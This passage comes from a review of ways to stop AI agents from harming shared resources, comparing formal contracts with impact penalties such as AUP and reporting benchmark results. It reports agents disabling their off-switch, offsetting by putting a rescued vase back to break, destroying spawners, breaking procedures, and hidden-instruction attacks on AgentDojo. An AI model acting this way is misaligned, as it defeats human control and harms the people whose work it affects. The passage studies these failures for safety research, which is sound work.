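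| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting and the second model achieved safety largely by refusing permitted work. When the researchers switched the agent to a weaker model, safety under prompting fell from 94% to 45%. ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98%, but its completion rate fell to 68%.

The contracts also helped against attackers who hide instructions in emails and other material the agent reads. When Xiao and colleagues applied them to recorded runs of 22 models on the AgentDojo benchmark, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call for ContrAgent to block. The contracts got their lists of legitimate recipients and targets partly from the benchmark's reference answers, which a real deployment would not have. Replaying recorded runs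 also cannot show what the agent would have tried after a block.

Checking whole runs can reveal faults that don't show in the final score. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the correct final result in all four attempts on 25–60% of tasks, depending on the field. On every one of those tasks, it broke a rule in at least one attempt. Much of this was due to a minor rule against sending text and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, it reached the correct result and followed the rules in all four attempts on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three fields.

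The contracts' greatest weakness was missing rules. They caught 75.1% of the 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs that broke a procedure. Perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded would have raised this only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to violations that their contracts did not cover.

### Promises that hold with a stated probability

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, treat an agent's compliance as a matter of probability. Their contracts contain hard constraints, where a single violation is a breach, and soft constraints, which the agent may violate if it recovers soon enough. An agent (*p*, δ, *k*)-satisfies a contract if, over a session,

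- the probability that it never violates a hard constraint is at least *p*;
- the probability that soft compliance, whenever it drops below 1 − δ, returns to that level within *k* steps is also at least *p*.

With *p* = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and *k* = 3, a session has at least a 95% chance of having no hard violation. There is also at least a 95% chance that every drop below 90% soft compliance ends within three steps.

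In 1,980 test sessions of the original framework with seven models, compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%. Recovery from soft violations varied much more, from 17% to 100%. The framework detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, but Bhardwaj and colleagues caution that those agents had no way to report them.

The original framework estimated the reliability of two agents in sequence by multiplying together each agent's probability of success and the probability of a sound handoff. This is valid only if their failures are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that assumption on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, scored by ordinary code. In the 6,000 tasks where both agents ran the same model, one failed 39.4% of the time and the other 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but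 both failed on 36.3%. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90.0% of the time.

Part of this could come from the first agent handing bad work to the second, but the pattern also appeared when the agents worked separately. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the association, but both agents still failed on 74% or 79% of the tasks where at least one failed, depending on the substitute. Using a substitute from another company brought no consistent further improvement.

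When two agents tend to fail on the same tasks, multiplying their success rates gives too low an estimate of the chance that both succeed. Multiplying their failure rates is dangerous when one agent is there to catch the other's mistakes, because the chance that both fail is much higher than the result. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor substitute for an independent checker.

Bhardwaj and colleagues replace the multiplication with a lower bound that makes no assumption about how failures are related. Without any information on overlap, this bound can be zero, because four agents that each succeed 75% of the time might each fail on a different quarter of the tasks. The researchers therefore measure how often pairs and trios of agents succeed together, put a confidence interval around each rate, and compute the lowest chance that all the agents succeed that fits all the intervals.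 For four agents on 717 tasks, single-agent and pair rates gave a lower bound of 24.6%. Adding the trios raised it to 41.2%, compared with an observed rate of 53.3%.

The floor applies only to the same mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents, so a model upgrade invalidates it. It can help an operator decide whether a group of agents is reliable enough to use. It is much less useful to the colleague with the log, since even a 99% chance of keeping the old entries allows a loss in one session in a hundred.

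### Steps, sequences and third parties

Jones's guarantee restricts only the agent's own steps, but a clause in a proof-carrying contract is a condition on the state that must hold no matter who changes the state. If a clause required the colleague's notes, *n*, to stay the same, the colleague's own edits would break it, and an accurate tool model would prevent the contract from starting. The designer could instead record which files the agent has written to and require that list to contain only *d* and *l*. The passport clause works the same way, by limiting the recorded recipients.

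Both approaches cover what happens during a tool call as well as the result. ContrAgent treats the call as a single event, but it can express conditions on a whole sequence, such as "at most two transfers" or "no refund before a policy check". Jones's guarantee can express these only if the state records past events. Ciliberto and colleagues allow such a record, so their clauses can cover sequences too. ContrAgent's disadvantage is that it tests calls, not their effects on files. If the agent can run arbitrary commands, a command that rewrites the log will pass unless a rule matches it. Agent Behavioral Contracts test each action separately and then attach a probability to the whole session.

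Even an outsider such as the auditor can rely on a guarantee in Jones's sense. But when a family and a travel agency agree on a contract, nobody checks it against what outsiders rely on, and it protects them only if the parties choose to include clauses that do. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an enforceable agreement can harm outsiders and even make a threat more credible. They suggest requiring approval or disclosure for some contracts. Their framework covers one agent under one contract, and they leave the case of several agents acting on shared resources to a second paper.

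### The cost of writing contracts

Most people are unlikely to write formal logic to book a hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that experts can prepare reusable *modules* for them, because most agreements involve the same few operations. A module contains the tools for one service, their models and the proofs about them. In a payment module, the software enters each instruction in a protected register before sending it to the bank. The register then includes every payment the bank might act on, even if the connection fails before a reply arrives. Once someone has proved this, contracts with different budgets can reuse the proof.

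Modules still have to be compatible. A hotel booking may run while the bank processes an earlier payment, so each module must allow for what can happen while the other is working. Ciliberto and colleagues say that Jones's rely-guarantee reasoning addresses this problem.

They expect AI to do most of the remaining work. Lean can prove routine arithmetic automatically, and language models can search for harder proofs. A mistaken proof wastes time but cannot get a forbidden call past a sound checker. Another AI system could draft the clauses from a plain description and check whether they permit unwelcome results, such as a trip whose flight and hotel dates don't match.

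Ciliberto and colleagues have published machine-checked proofs of their theory, along with an implementation. They have not yet measured whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, how long agents take to find proofs, or whether the whole system costs less than other safeguards.

ContrAgent provides some evidence for a simpler kind of contract. A language model drafted the rules and people reviewed them. The same SOPBench rules worked on recorded runs from 23 models, wrongly blocking fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of them. But those tasks came with explicit written procedures, and the rules still missed a quarter of the violations. Better automated proofs would not have caught these, because the contracts had no condition that covered them.

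## The case for penalizing measured impact

Supporters of impact penalties expect any list of rules to have gaps, as ContrAgent's contracts did. Because a list protects only what it names, they would rather penalize disruption in general, which gives the agent a reason to leave alone even things nobody thought to list.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) argues that even a carelessly chosen goal would be fairly safe to give a very powerful AI system if the system changed very little beyond its task. "Filter spam in this account" is a harmless goal for a weak system, but a powerful one could achieve it by shutting down the internet. The designer can add "and don't kill anyone", then "and don't imprison anyone", and so on, but the more the system can affect, the longer this list has to be. A low-impact system would filter a few more messages and leave everything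 else alone. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim as an AI that achieves something while doing as little in the world as possible, though they concede that this is hard to formalize.

A second argument is that designers may correct a mistake too late, for example after a factory robot has already broken the equipment it needs. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore want the agent to stay able to pursue many different goals. Breaking a vase hampers every goal that involves vases, and the goal the designers should have written may be one of them. An agent that avoids such losses can protect that goal without knowing what it is.

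### Task reward minus a penalty

Most of these proposals have the same form. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and reaches state *s′*, it receives

*r*(*s*, *a*) − λ · *d*(*s′*, *z*)

Here *r* is the task reward, λ is the penalty weight, *z* is the *baseline* state against which the designer measures impact, and *d* is the *deviation measure*, the distance between the actual state and the baseline.

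Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's objective as *U* = *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is the value of the task, *R* is the impact and μ is the weight on impact. They cap *u* but not *R*. Without the cap, a large enough gain in the task could outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the system on. To measure deviation, they would choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *v* stands for one possible combination of their values, the impact could be

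*R* = max over *v* of | P(*v* | on) − P(*v* | off) |

Armstrong and Levinstein measure impact as the largest difference that turning the system on makes to the probability of any combination of values for a set of variables. These can include variables nobody cares about, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Their idea is that a system could not gain great power without disturbing at least some of the variables.

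They use probabilities because even trivial actions can have large consequences. Suppose the system serves a capricious voter apricots for breakfast, and the apricots sway the vote that decides a very close election. The outcome matters a great deal, but nobody could have predicted it from the breakfast, so the system's impact should still count as low.

### Three baselines

Nobody can compute billions of variables for two possible futures, so later researchers worked with *gridworlds*, simple board-like environments where an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues treated the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices and tested the combinations. They scored each combination on a scale where 1 is the behavior the designer wanted and 0 is a specific kind of bad behavior. They also tuned λ for each one, so a poorly chosen weight is unlikely to explain a failure.

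The simplest baseline is the *starting state*. It fails when something other than the agent changes the world. In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to how it started, and the agent is penalized for that. Under two of the three deviation measures, the agent learned to remove the dish and scored 0, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty. In the shared workspace, the colleague's new log entries would count as damage under this baseline, and the agent could reduce its penalty by deleting them.

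The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it, and every measure did well on the sushi test. But this baseline can fail the vase test, in which the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent receives a penalty at every step while the vase stays intact. Under most of the measures, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. The exceptions were mainly measures that ignore reversible changes, since these don't penalize lifting the vase off.

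Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. After the agent rescues the vase, the next baseline contains a rescued vase. The agent then receives no further penalty for keeping the vase safe, but would receive a new one for putting it back. All the measures passed both tests with this baseline.

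This baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine the agent standing idle from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compare the futures that follow. The vase breaks only in the future that follows from the actual state, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

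Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it would be disastrous. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, because the baseline already includes a wrecked car. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, warn that such an agent might even decide that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but designers would need a different one for every task.

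Two other proposals change which effects the agent is penalized for. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks*, a later paper by Krakovna and others, filters out future tasks that would have been impossible anyway under a default course of action. An agent in the sushi restaurant then has no reason to save the dish for later. *All's Well That Ends Well* proposes penalties that depend only on the agent's final impact, so the agent receives no overall penalty for a temporary disturbance that it puts right.

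*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same comparison to language-model agents. It calls an action side-effect-bearing if it changes what is likely to happen to an external record, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot easily undo the change alone. A contract specifies which records count, so the definition still relies on a list.

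### Three deviation measures

The simplest measure asks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the *reachability* of state *y* from state *x*. If the agent can reach *y* in *N* steps at best, then *R*(*x*; *y*) = γ*ᴺ*, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, reachability is simply the chance of ever getting there. *Unreachability* is

*d*(*s*, *z*) = 1 − *R*(*s*; *z*)

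Any irreversible action brings the penalty to its maximum of 1, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. In the box test, an agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box down into a corner, where the box stays forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either push, so both receive a penalty of 1, and the agent chose the corner under every baseline.

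*Relative reachability* looks at every state the agent could have reached from the baseline, and averages the losses:

*d*(*s*, *z*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*z*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Once the box is in a corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. Pushing it there therefore incurs a larger penalty than pushing it to the right, and the agent took the longer route.

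Suppose the workspace's state depends only on whether the draft is edited, whether the notes *n* are intact and whether the backup *b* exists, which makes eight states. The agent can undo an edit but cannot bring back *n* or *b*. From the starting state it can reach all eight. After deleting *b* it can reach only four, so with γ = 1 the relative reachability penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After destroying *n* as well it can reach only two, and the penalty rises to 6/8 = 0.75. An unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases, so it would give an agent that had already deleted the backup no reason to spare the notes.

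*Attainable utility* replaces the states with *auxiliary goals*, which are goals other than the task. If *G* is the set of auxiliary goals and *V*_g(*s*) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect for goal *g* starting from *s*, then

*d*(*s*, *z*) = (1/|*G*|) Σ_g | *V*_g(*z*) − *V*_g(*s*) |

Relative reachability is roughly a special case of attainable utility with one goal for every state, except that it counts only losses. Attainable utility needs far fewer calculations in a large world because a designer can use a handful of goals instead of comparing every pair of states.

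Turner and colleagues penalize gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, because people must be able to switch the agent off. An agent can achieve nothing after it is shut down, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, but a penalty on all change would. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty also discourages some changes people want.

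Turner and colleagues tested these choices by changing their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), one part at a time. They used five gridworlds to check whether the agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, rescue a vase and then put it back, or stop a pallet on its way to a person.

| Version | Tests it failed |
|---|---|
| AUP: stepwise inaction, all changes count | None |
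| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Vase |
| AUP penalizing only losses | Off-switch |
| AUP without a model for looking ahead | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

The first four versions and relative reachability planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, which no agent has outside a gridworld. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their baseline and penalized gains. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the effects of baselines and counting gains than about which of the two measures is better.

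### Pricing the deleted backup

We can now calculate what the agent in the workspace would do. Suppose that deleting *b* gains it 0.5 in task reward compared with a slower route. The designer has chosen two auxiliary goals, "publish the notes" and "restore from backup". AUP compares the Q-values of acting and of doing nothing for each goal:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ | *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing) |

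| Auxiliary goal | Q-value if the agent does nothing | Q-value if it deletes *b* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the notes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Restore from backup | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The penalty for deleting the backup is 0.8. If the slower route has no penalty, the agent gains 0.5 − 0.8λ by deleting the backup. At λ = 0.5 the gain is 0.1, so the agent deletes it. The gain falls to zero at λ = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and above that weight the agent leaves the backup alone.

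That threshold depends on how the designer adds up the changes. Turner and colleagues' full method divides the penalty by the total Q-value of doing nothing, here 1.7, which raises the threshold to about 1.06. A later version averages the changes over the goals, which raises it to 1.25. The threshold also rises with the agent's gain from deleting *b*. Under the plain sum, a gain of 2 instead of 0.5 would raise it to 2.5. A designer who doesn't know how much the agent could gain from shortcuts can't be sure that a given λ is high enough. This is one reason that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that is adjusted during use.

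Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight, λ, and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In their gridworlds, a scaled penalty with λ above 1 kept the agent from ever finishing its task. Reaching the goal ended the run, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero, so finishing the task counted as a large side effect.

Having to choose the goals seems to bring the list back. If the designer had chosen only "publish the notes", the penalty for deleting *b* would be zero, and no weight on the penalty could protect it. Turner and colleagues reply that the goals don't have to be good ones. They generated theirs by giving every state a random reward, and as few as five of these goals stopped the agent from pushing the crate into a corner. Their explanation is that values for different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an action that ruins one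 goal usually harms many others. A random goal could protect *b* if some of the states it favors can be reached only while *b* exists.

### Counting what others lose

AUP values each auxiliary goal by how well the agent itself could achieve it. Suppose only the colleague has permission to restore the backup. "Restore from backup" is then worth 0 to the agent both before and after the deletion, so the penalty is 0 and the agent deletes *b* however heavily the penalty is weighted.

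Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, address this by measuring what other people lose. They imagine students sharing a kitchen, where a robot cooks first and others use the room afterwards. The robot doesn't control the others and may not know exactly what they want. It has a set of *value functions*, each of which says how well someone could do from a given state, and a probability P(*V*) for each. When the robot finishes in state *s*, its reward for that last step is

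α₁ · *r* + γ · α₂ · *F*(*s*)

*F* measures how good the final state is for the others. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set how much the robot cares about its own reward and about theirs. There are three versions of *F*:

- the expected value, Σ P(*V*) · *V*(*s*);
- the worst case, which is the lowest *V*(*s*) among the value functions with nonzero probability;
- the value without credit for improvements, Σ P(*V*) · min(*V*(*s*), *V*(*s*₀)), where *s*₀ is the starting state.

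The last version comes closest to a penalty on interference, because the agent loses reward for making someone worse off but gains nothing for making them better off. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the colleague is counting on the backup, in which case deleting it would reduce the colleague's value from 0.8 to 0. The expected loss is 0.4. With α₁ = 1 and no discounting, the agent spares *b* if α₂ is above 1.25. It doesn't matter whether the agent could have restored the backup itself.

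The kitchen experiments compared this approach with a penalty based only on the agent's own future tasks. In one, preparing food left traces of peanut. The agent with the self-interested penalty spent one step cleaning, which left a cook with an allergy unable to use the kitchen. The considerate agent spent two steps disinfecting the kitchen. In another, a tall agent with the self-interested penalty put the salt on the top shelf, and the next, shorter cook needed an extra step to get it.

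These two experiments used the expected value, which also rewards helping. An agent that didn't need the oven turned it on anyway, which took one step and saved the next cook two. But an agent can help too much. In a larger gridworld where agents share the only key to a workshop, a small α₂ was enough to make the first agent return the key, with little loss to its own reward. At higher values it carried materials to the workshop for the next agent, and the two agents' average reward fell. In another test, an agent that cared strongly about a neighbor's garden paid 50 to build a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

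The 2022 formulas assume that the others act only after the agent has finished. An earlier version, *Be Considerate* (2021), also covers people working at the same time as the agent, as in the shared workspace. The agent then receives a share of the reward it expects the others to be collecting at each step. If the agent keeps a tool from a shared shed long after it has finished using it, the delay to the others reduces the agent's own reward.

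Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list three weaknesses. If the agent has wrong beliefs about what others value, it may fail to help them or even harm them. An agent that expects a penalty when it finishes may have an incentive never to finish. People's rewards may also be on completely different scales, which makes the caring coefficients hard to choose. The first weakness is the most serious for the workspace, because the agent may have no evidence about who needs *b*.

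An agent can also make people worse off without damaging anything they own. If the agent moves the colleague's notes to another folder, the notes are intact but the colleague looks for them in the wrong place. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends an existing method so that, in certain cases, an agent avoids some effects on what others know and believe.

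Other researchers have the agent imagine itself in someone else's position. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) projects the agent's own rewards onto others and presents this method as a complement to general impact penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows why an agent might need both. In its gridworld, based on a Chinese story, a person is trapped in a large vat and the agent can free them only by smashing it. With an AUP-style penalty alone, the agent left the vat intact 99.7% of the time and rescued the person 0.3% of the time. Adding an empathy term raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. When the vat was empty, the agent with both terms still left it intact 99.2% of the time.

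### SafeLife, 2019–2020

A gridworld with one vase can't show whether a penalty protects things nobody thought of, because the designer put the vase there to test it. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to make such tests harder. Its levels are large grids of living and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many living neighbors it has. The agent earns reward for creating patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect the reward. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

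To score side effects, they ran each level with and without the agent and measured how much the typical arrangement of cells differed between the two. They used this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would only learn to protect whatever the test measured. For training, they used a crude penalty with a starting-state baseline, which deducted λ for each cell that differed from its initial state. The table gives average results over 100 levels of each kind, scaled so that 1 is the maximum.

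| Task | λ | Task performance | Damage to green cells | Damage to yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | none present |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | none present |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | none present |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Without spawners, the penalty reduced damage but made the agent worse at the task. With spawners, it made the agent far more destructive toward the yellow cells. The agent without a penalty had left them alone, since its score of about 0.1 there is just random variation. The penalized agent destroyed the spawners to stop new cells from appearing, for the same reason that the agent in the restaurant removed the sushi.

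In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP on SafeLife. They used a single auxiliary goal and let the agent learn it in three stages.

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, and that number became the reward for the auxiliary goal.
2. For the next million steps, a second network learned Q-values for this goal.
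3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The comparison was with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
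| Remove patterns | About equal | About 75% |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

The spawner result is the most impressive because the starting-state penalty had failed in this kind of changing world. When Turner and colleagues ran a similar penalty on the same task, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. On the two harder tasks without spawners, the agent caused less damage with that crude penalty than with AUP, but it also earned less reward.

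The results depended heavily on the settings. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP with a final λ of 0.1 earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward with about half its side effects. Raising λ to 0.5 cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and with λ at 5 the agent stopped moving. If the gridworld results had carried over, adding auxiliary goals should have helped, but with eight goals the reward fell to 0.2, and the researchers did not know why.

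Turner and colleagues mostly tested agents on the same eight levels used for training. When every run took place on a new level, one version of AUP still matched the unpenalized agent's reward, but it lowered the side-effect score by only about 22%. The agents were small networks trained from scratch, and the experiments are six or seven years old. The results show that a penalty based on an almost arbitrary goal can partly protect things its designers never named.

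### What the agent learns and what the designer writes

Different methods learn different parts of the penalty. In the original AUP, the designer writes the formula, chooses λ and generates the auxiliary goals. The agent learns only the Q-values. After taking action *a* in state *s* and reaching *s′*, it updates its estimate for each auxiliary goal *i*:

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + α [ *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + γ max *Q*ᵢ(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ]

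*R*ᵢ is the reward for that goal, α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is over the next actions *a′*. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty converges to the correct value if the world has finitely many states and the agent explores enough. Until then, the agent uses inaccurate penalties. For example, an agent that has never tried to restore a backup may assign no penalty to deleting it.

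The SafeLife version of AUP learned the auxiliary goal as well. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) learned the safety term itself by training a separate "safety agent" on SafeLife's side-effect signal, so that the safety agent could be reused for other tasks. This makes the limit easier to transfer, but someone must first provide the signal.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn a weight for each state in the relative reachability formula, so that an agent would be penalized more for losing a colleague's notes than for losing a scratch file. They doubt that feedback alone could teach an agent to avoid side effects in general, because that would depend on how varied the examples were and how well the agent generalized from them. They expect a written penalty to be more reliable, with human feedback as an addition.

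*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) points out that people can define a trade-off between finishing a task and preserving options without knowing how to instill it in an AI. A high penalty during training makes low-impact behavior more likely, but what the agent does in unfamiliar situations depends on how it generalizes.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Researchers have since applied penalties to agents built on language models, though these penalties are narrower than AUP. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with a reward for the outcome and a separate penalty for breaking stated rules, such as "read before you mutate" or a ban on repeating a request that someone has just refused. On system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes learned to do the tasks but broke the rules. When the penalty was added, nearly all runs were free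 of violations and success stayed high. On a harder benchmark that the model rarely solved, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth without a clear change in the success rate.

This is good evidence that a penalty can change a language model's behavior without making the model useless. But a designer had to write the rules, so it doesn't test whether a general penalty can protect things nobody listed.

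*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies a setting closer to the shared workspace, where one agent asks another for a favor and granting it can damage an absent team's work. Penalizing harmful favors reduced the rate of harm among favors designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of requests agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. The researchers also tried giving agents automatic checks that identified which of their earlier edits had broken something downstream. The results with these checks suggest that agents can keep granting favors while choosing safer ways to carry them out.

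## What each can and cannot express

Guarantee conditions are well suited to limits on a single change. The guarantee for the shared workspace already contains two of them: the notes stay the same (*n′* = *n*), and the log only gains entries at the end (*l* ≼ *l′*). A rule about a lock is just as short. To let the agent change the draft only while it holds the lock, the designer requires

*d′* = *d*, or *holder* = agent

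where *holder* is a variable that records who has the lock before the step.

Hayes, Jones and Meinicke (2024), in *Handling expression evaluation under interference*, acknowledge that describing interference by relations between two states limits what developers can express, but they have found such relations adequate for useful examples. Jones (2018), in *Exploring limits of Rely-Guarantee approach*, calls the weakness intentional, because a specification should contain as little information as possible about the other programs. In earlier slides, Jones warned that a more powerful notation can make reasoning intractable. Whether the restriction is worthwhile for AI agents depends on which kinds of damage it cannot express.

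### Harm that builds up over many steps

An agent that guarantees to delete at most one file per step can still delete all 100 files in a folder in 100 steps. Like the limit of one log entry per step, this guarantee isn't transitive. A transitive guarantee couldn't limit the total either, because a transitive relation that allows one deletion has to allow any number. If a step of type *g* must happen exactly once, Hayes gives the closest guarantee condition as "every step is of type *g* or changes nothing", which allows any number of *g* steps.

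Consent can fail in the same way, because a person may agree to each of several disclosures but not to their combined effect. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent on such a task. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent's actions passed their individual checks but together exceeded what the user had agreed to. A guard that checked actions only against the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that accounted for their combination eliminated the failures.

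The usual repair is to add a *bookkeeping variable*, also called an auxiliary or ghost variable, which stores part of the history in the current state. Let *F* be the set of files and let *c* count the agent's deletions, starting at 0. The designer can limit the agent to three deletions by requiring that every step satisfy

*c′* ≥ *c* + |*F* − *F′*| and *c′* ≤ 3

where |*F* − *F′*| is the number of files the step removed. Once *c* reaches 3, the agent can't remove another file. The new relation is also transitive, because the number of files missing after two steps can't exceed the total that the two steps removed.

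Amadio explains that, in a proof, such variables don't affect what the program does, and the developer erases them afterwards. A checker that enforces the limit during a run must keep the counter, and the designer must make sure the agent can't reset it.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers a gate that decides whether to allow each irreversible action before it happens, never lets a violation through and never interferes with a compliant run. Assuming the gate can evaluate the policy's terms correctly, it can enforce a policy if and only if every violation occurs at some definite point and the gate's memory can represent the relevant history. For example, a gate with one counter per recipient per day can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. No amount of memory lets it enforce "a confirmation eventually follows every payment", because it can't take back a payment,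 and blocking one would interfere with runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

Ray's results also support Jones's warning about power. If a policy uses two counters that can fall as well as rise, no algorithm can always decide whether the policy is trivial. An algorithm can decide this for a restricted class of policies, including spending caps, whose counters only rise.

### The garbage collector

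Bookkeeping is less satisfactory when the order of someone else's steps matters. *The Complexity of Interference* (Yatapanage, 2026) studies a *garbage collector*, a program that frees memory no longer in use. The memory consists of linked nodes, and another program, the Mutator, keeps changing the links while the Collector runs.

The Collector starts with a few marked root nodes and marks everything that marked nodes link to. It repeats this until a round adds no new marks, then frees every unmarked node. The method can go wrong if the Mutator interferes:

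1. The Collector examines node A, finds no links and moves on.
2. The Mutator adds a link from A to C.
3. The Mutator removes the link from B to C.
4. The Collector examines B, finds no links and finishes the round without marking C.
5. The Collector frees C, although A now uses it.

An agent tidying a folder could make the same mistake. Suppose it checks the documents one by one for links to a figure, and a colleague moves the only link from a document the agent hasn't read to one it has. The agent finds no link and deletes the figure as unused.

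Mordechai Ben-Ari's 1984 algorithm avoids this by requiring the Mutator to mark C after linking to it and before making any other change. The new mark makes the Collector run another round. The Collector therefore relies on the Mutator to link, mark and delete in that order. A rely condition can't express this order because it relates only the first and last states of a block of steps by other processes. The Mutator might also pause between linking and marking. Jones describes the correctness argument as involving three states, one more than a relation can compare. Jones and Yatapanage had already concluded in *Investigating the limits of rely/guarantee relations* (2019) that the last step in developing the collector seemed just beyond the method's reach.

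A bookkeeping variable can record which node the Mutator still has to mark. The Collector's rely condition then requires the Mutator to mark that node before doing anything else. But this makes the Collector's specification depend on how the Mutator works, which the method was supposed to avoid. Jones warns that, taken to the extreme, such variables can determine the other program's entire code. A developer can state the order directly in temporal logic, but then has to reason about whole runs.

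Yatapanage proposes an extra proof rule called Holds For All. The Collector has a private set *s* of nodes that it doesn't expect to check again. The Mutator's developer doesn't know what is in *s*, so instead proves a result about every possible set *w*. Let *G* be the Mutator's guarantee, *p* a property of a set in one state, and *q* a relation between the states before and after the Mutator's interference. The rule requires that

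- *p*(*s*, σ) is true at the start;
- for every set *w*, *G*(σ, σ′) and *p*(*w*, σ) together imply *q*(*w*, σ, σ′);
- *p*(*s*, σ) and *q*(*s*, σ, σ′) together imply the Collector's rely condition.

Any change from σ to σ′ that satisfies *G* then also satisfies the rely condition. For the garbage collector, *p* is the condition that no marked node in the set links to an unmarked one. The condition *q* is that either the Collector can still find any such unmarked node by another route, or the number of marked nodes has risen, which forces another round.

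A two-state relation still cannot express order, so the rule replaces the order with the requirement it served, which is that the Collector must not miss a node in use. The node due for marking still appears in the Mutator's conditions but no longer in the Collector's. A developer has to find suitable *p* and *q*, and this algorithm is notoriously difficult. Even Ben-Ari's own correctness proof was flawed. Yatapanage is still checking the new proofs by computer.

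### Lost options and unlikely losses

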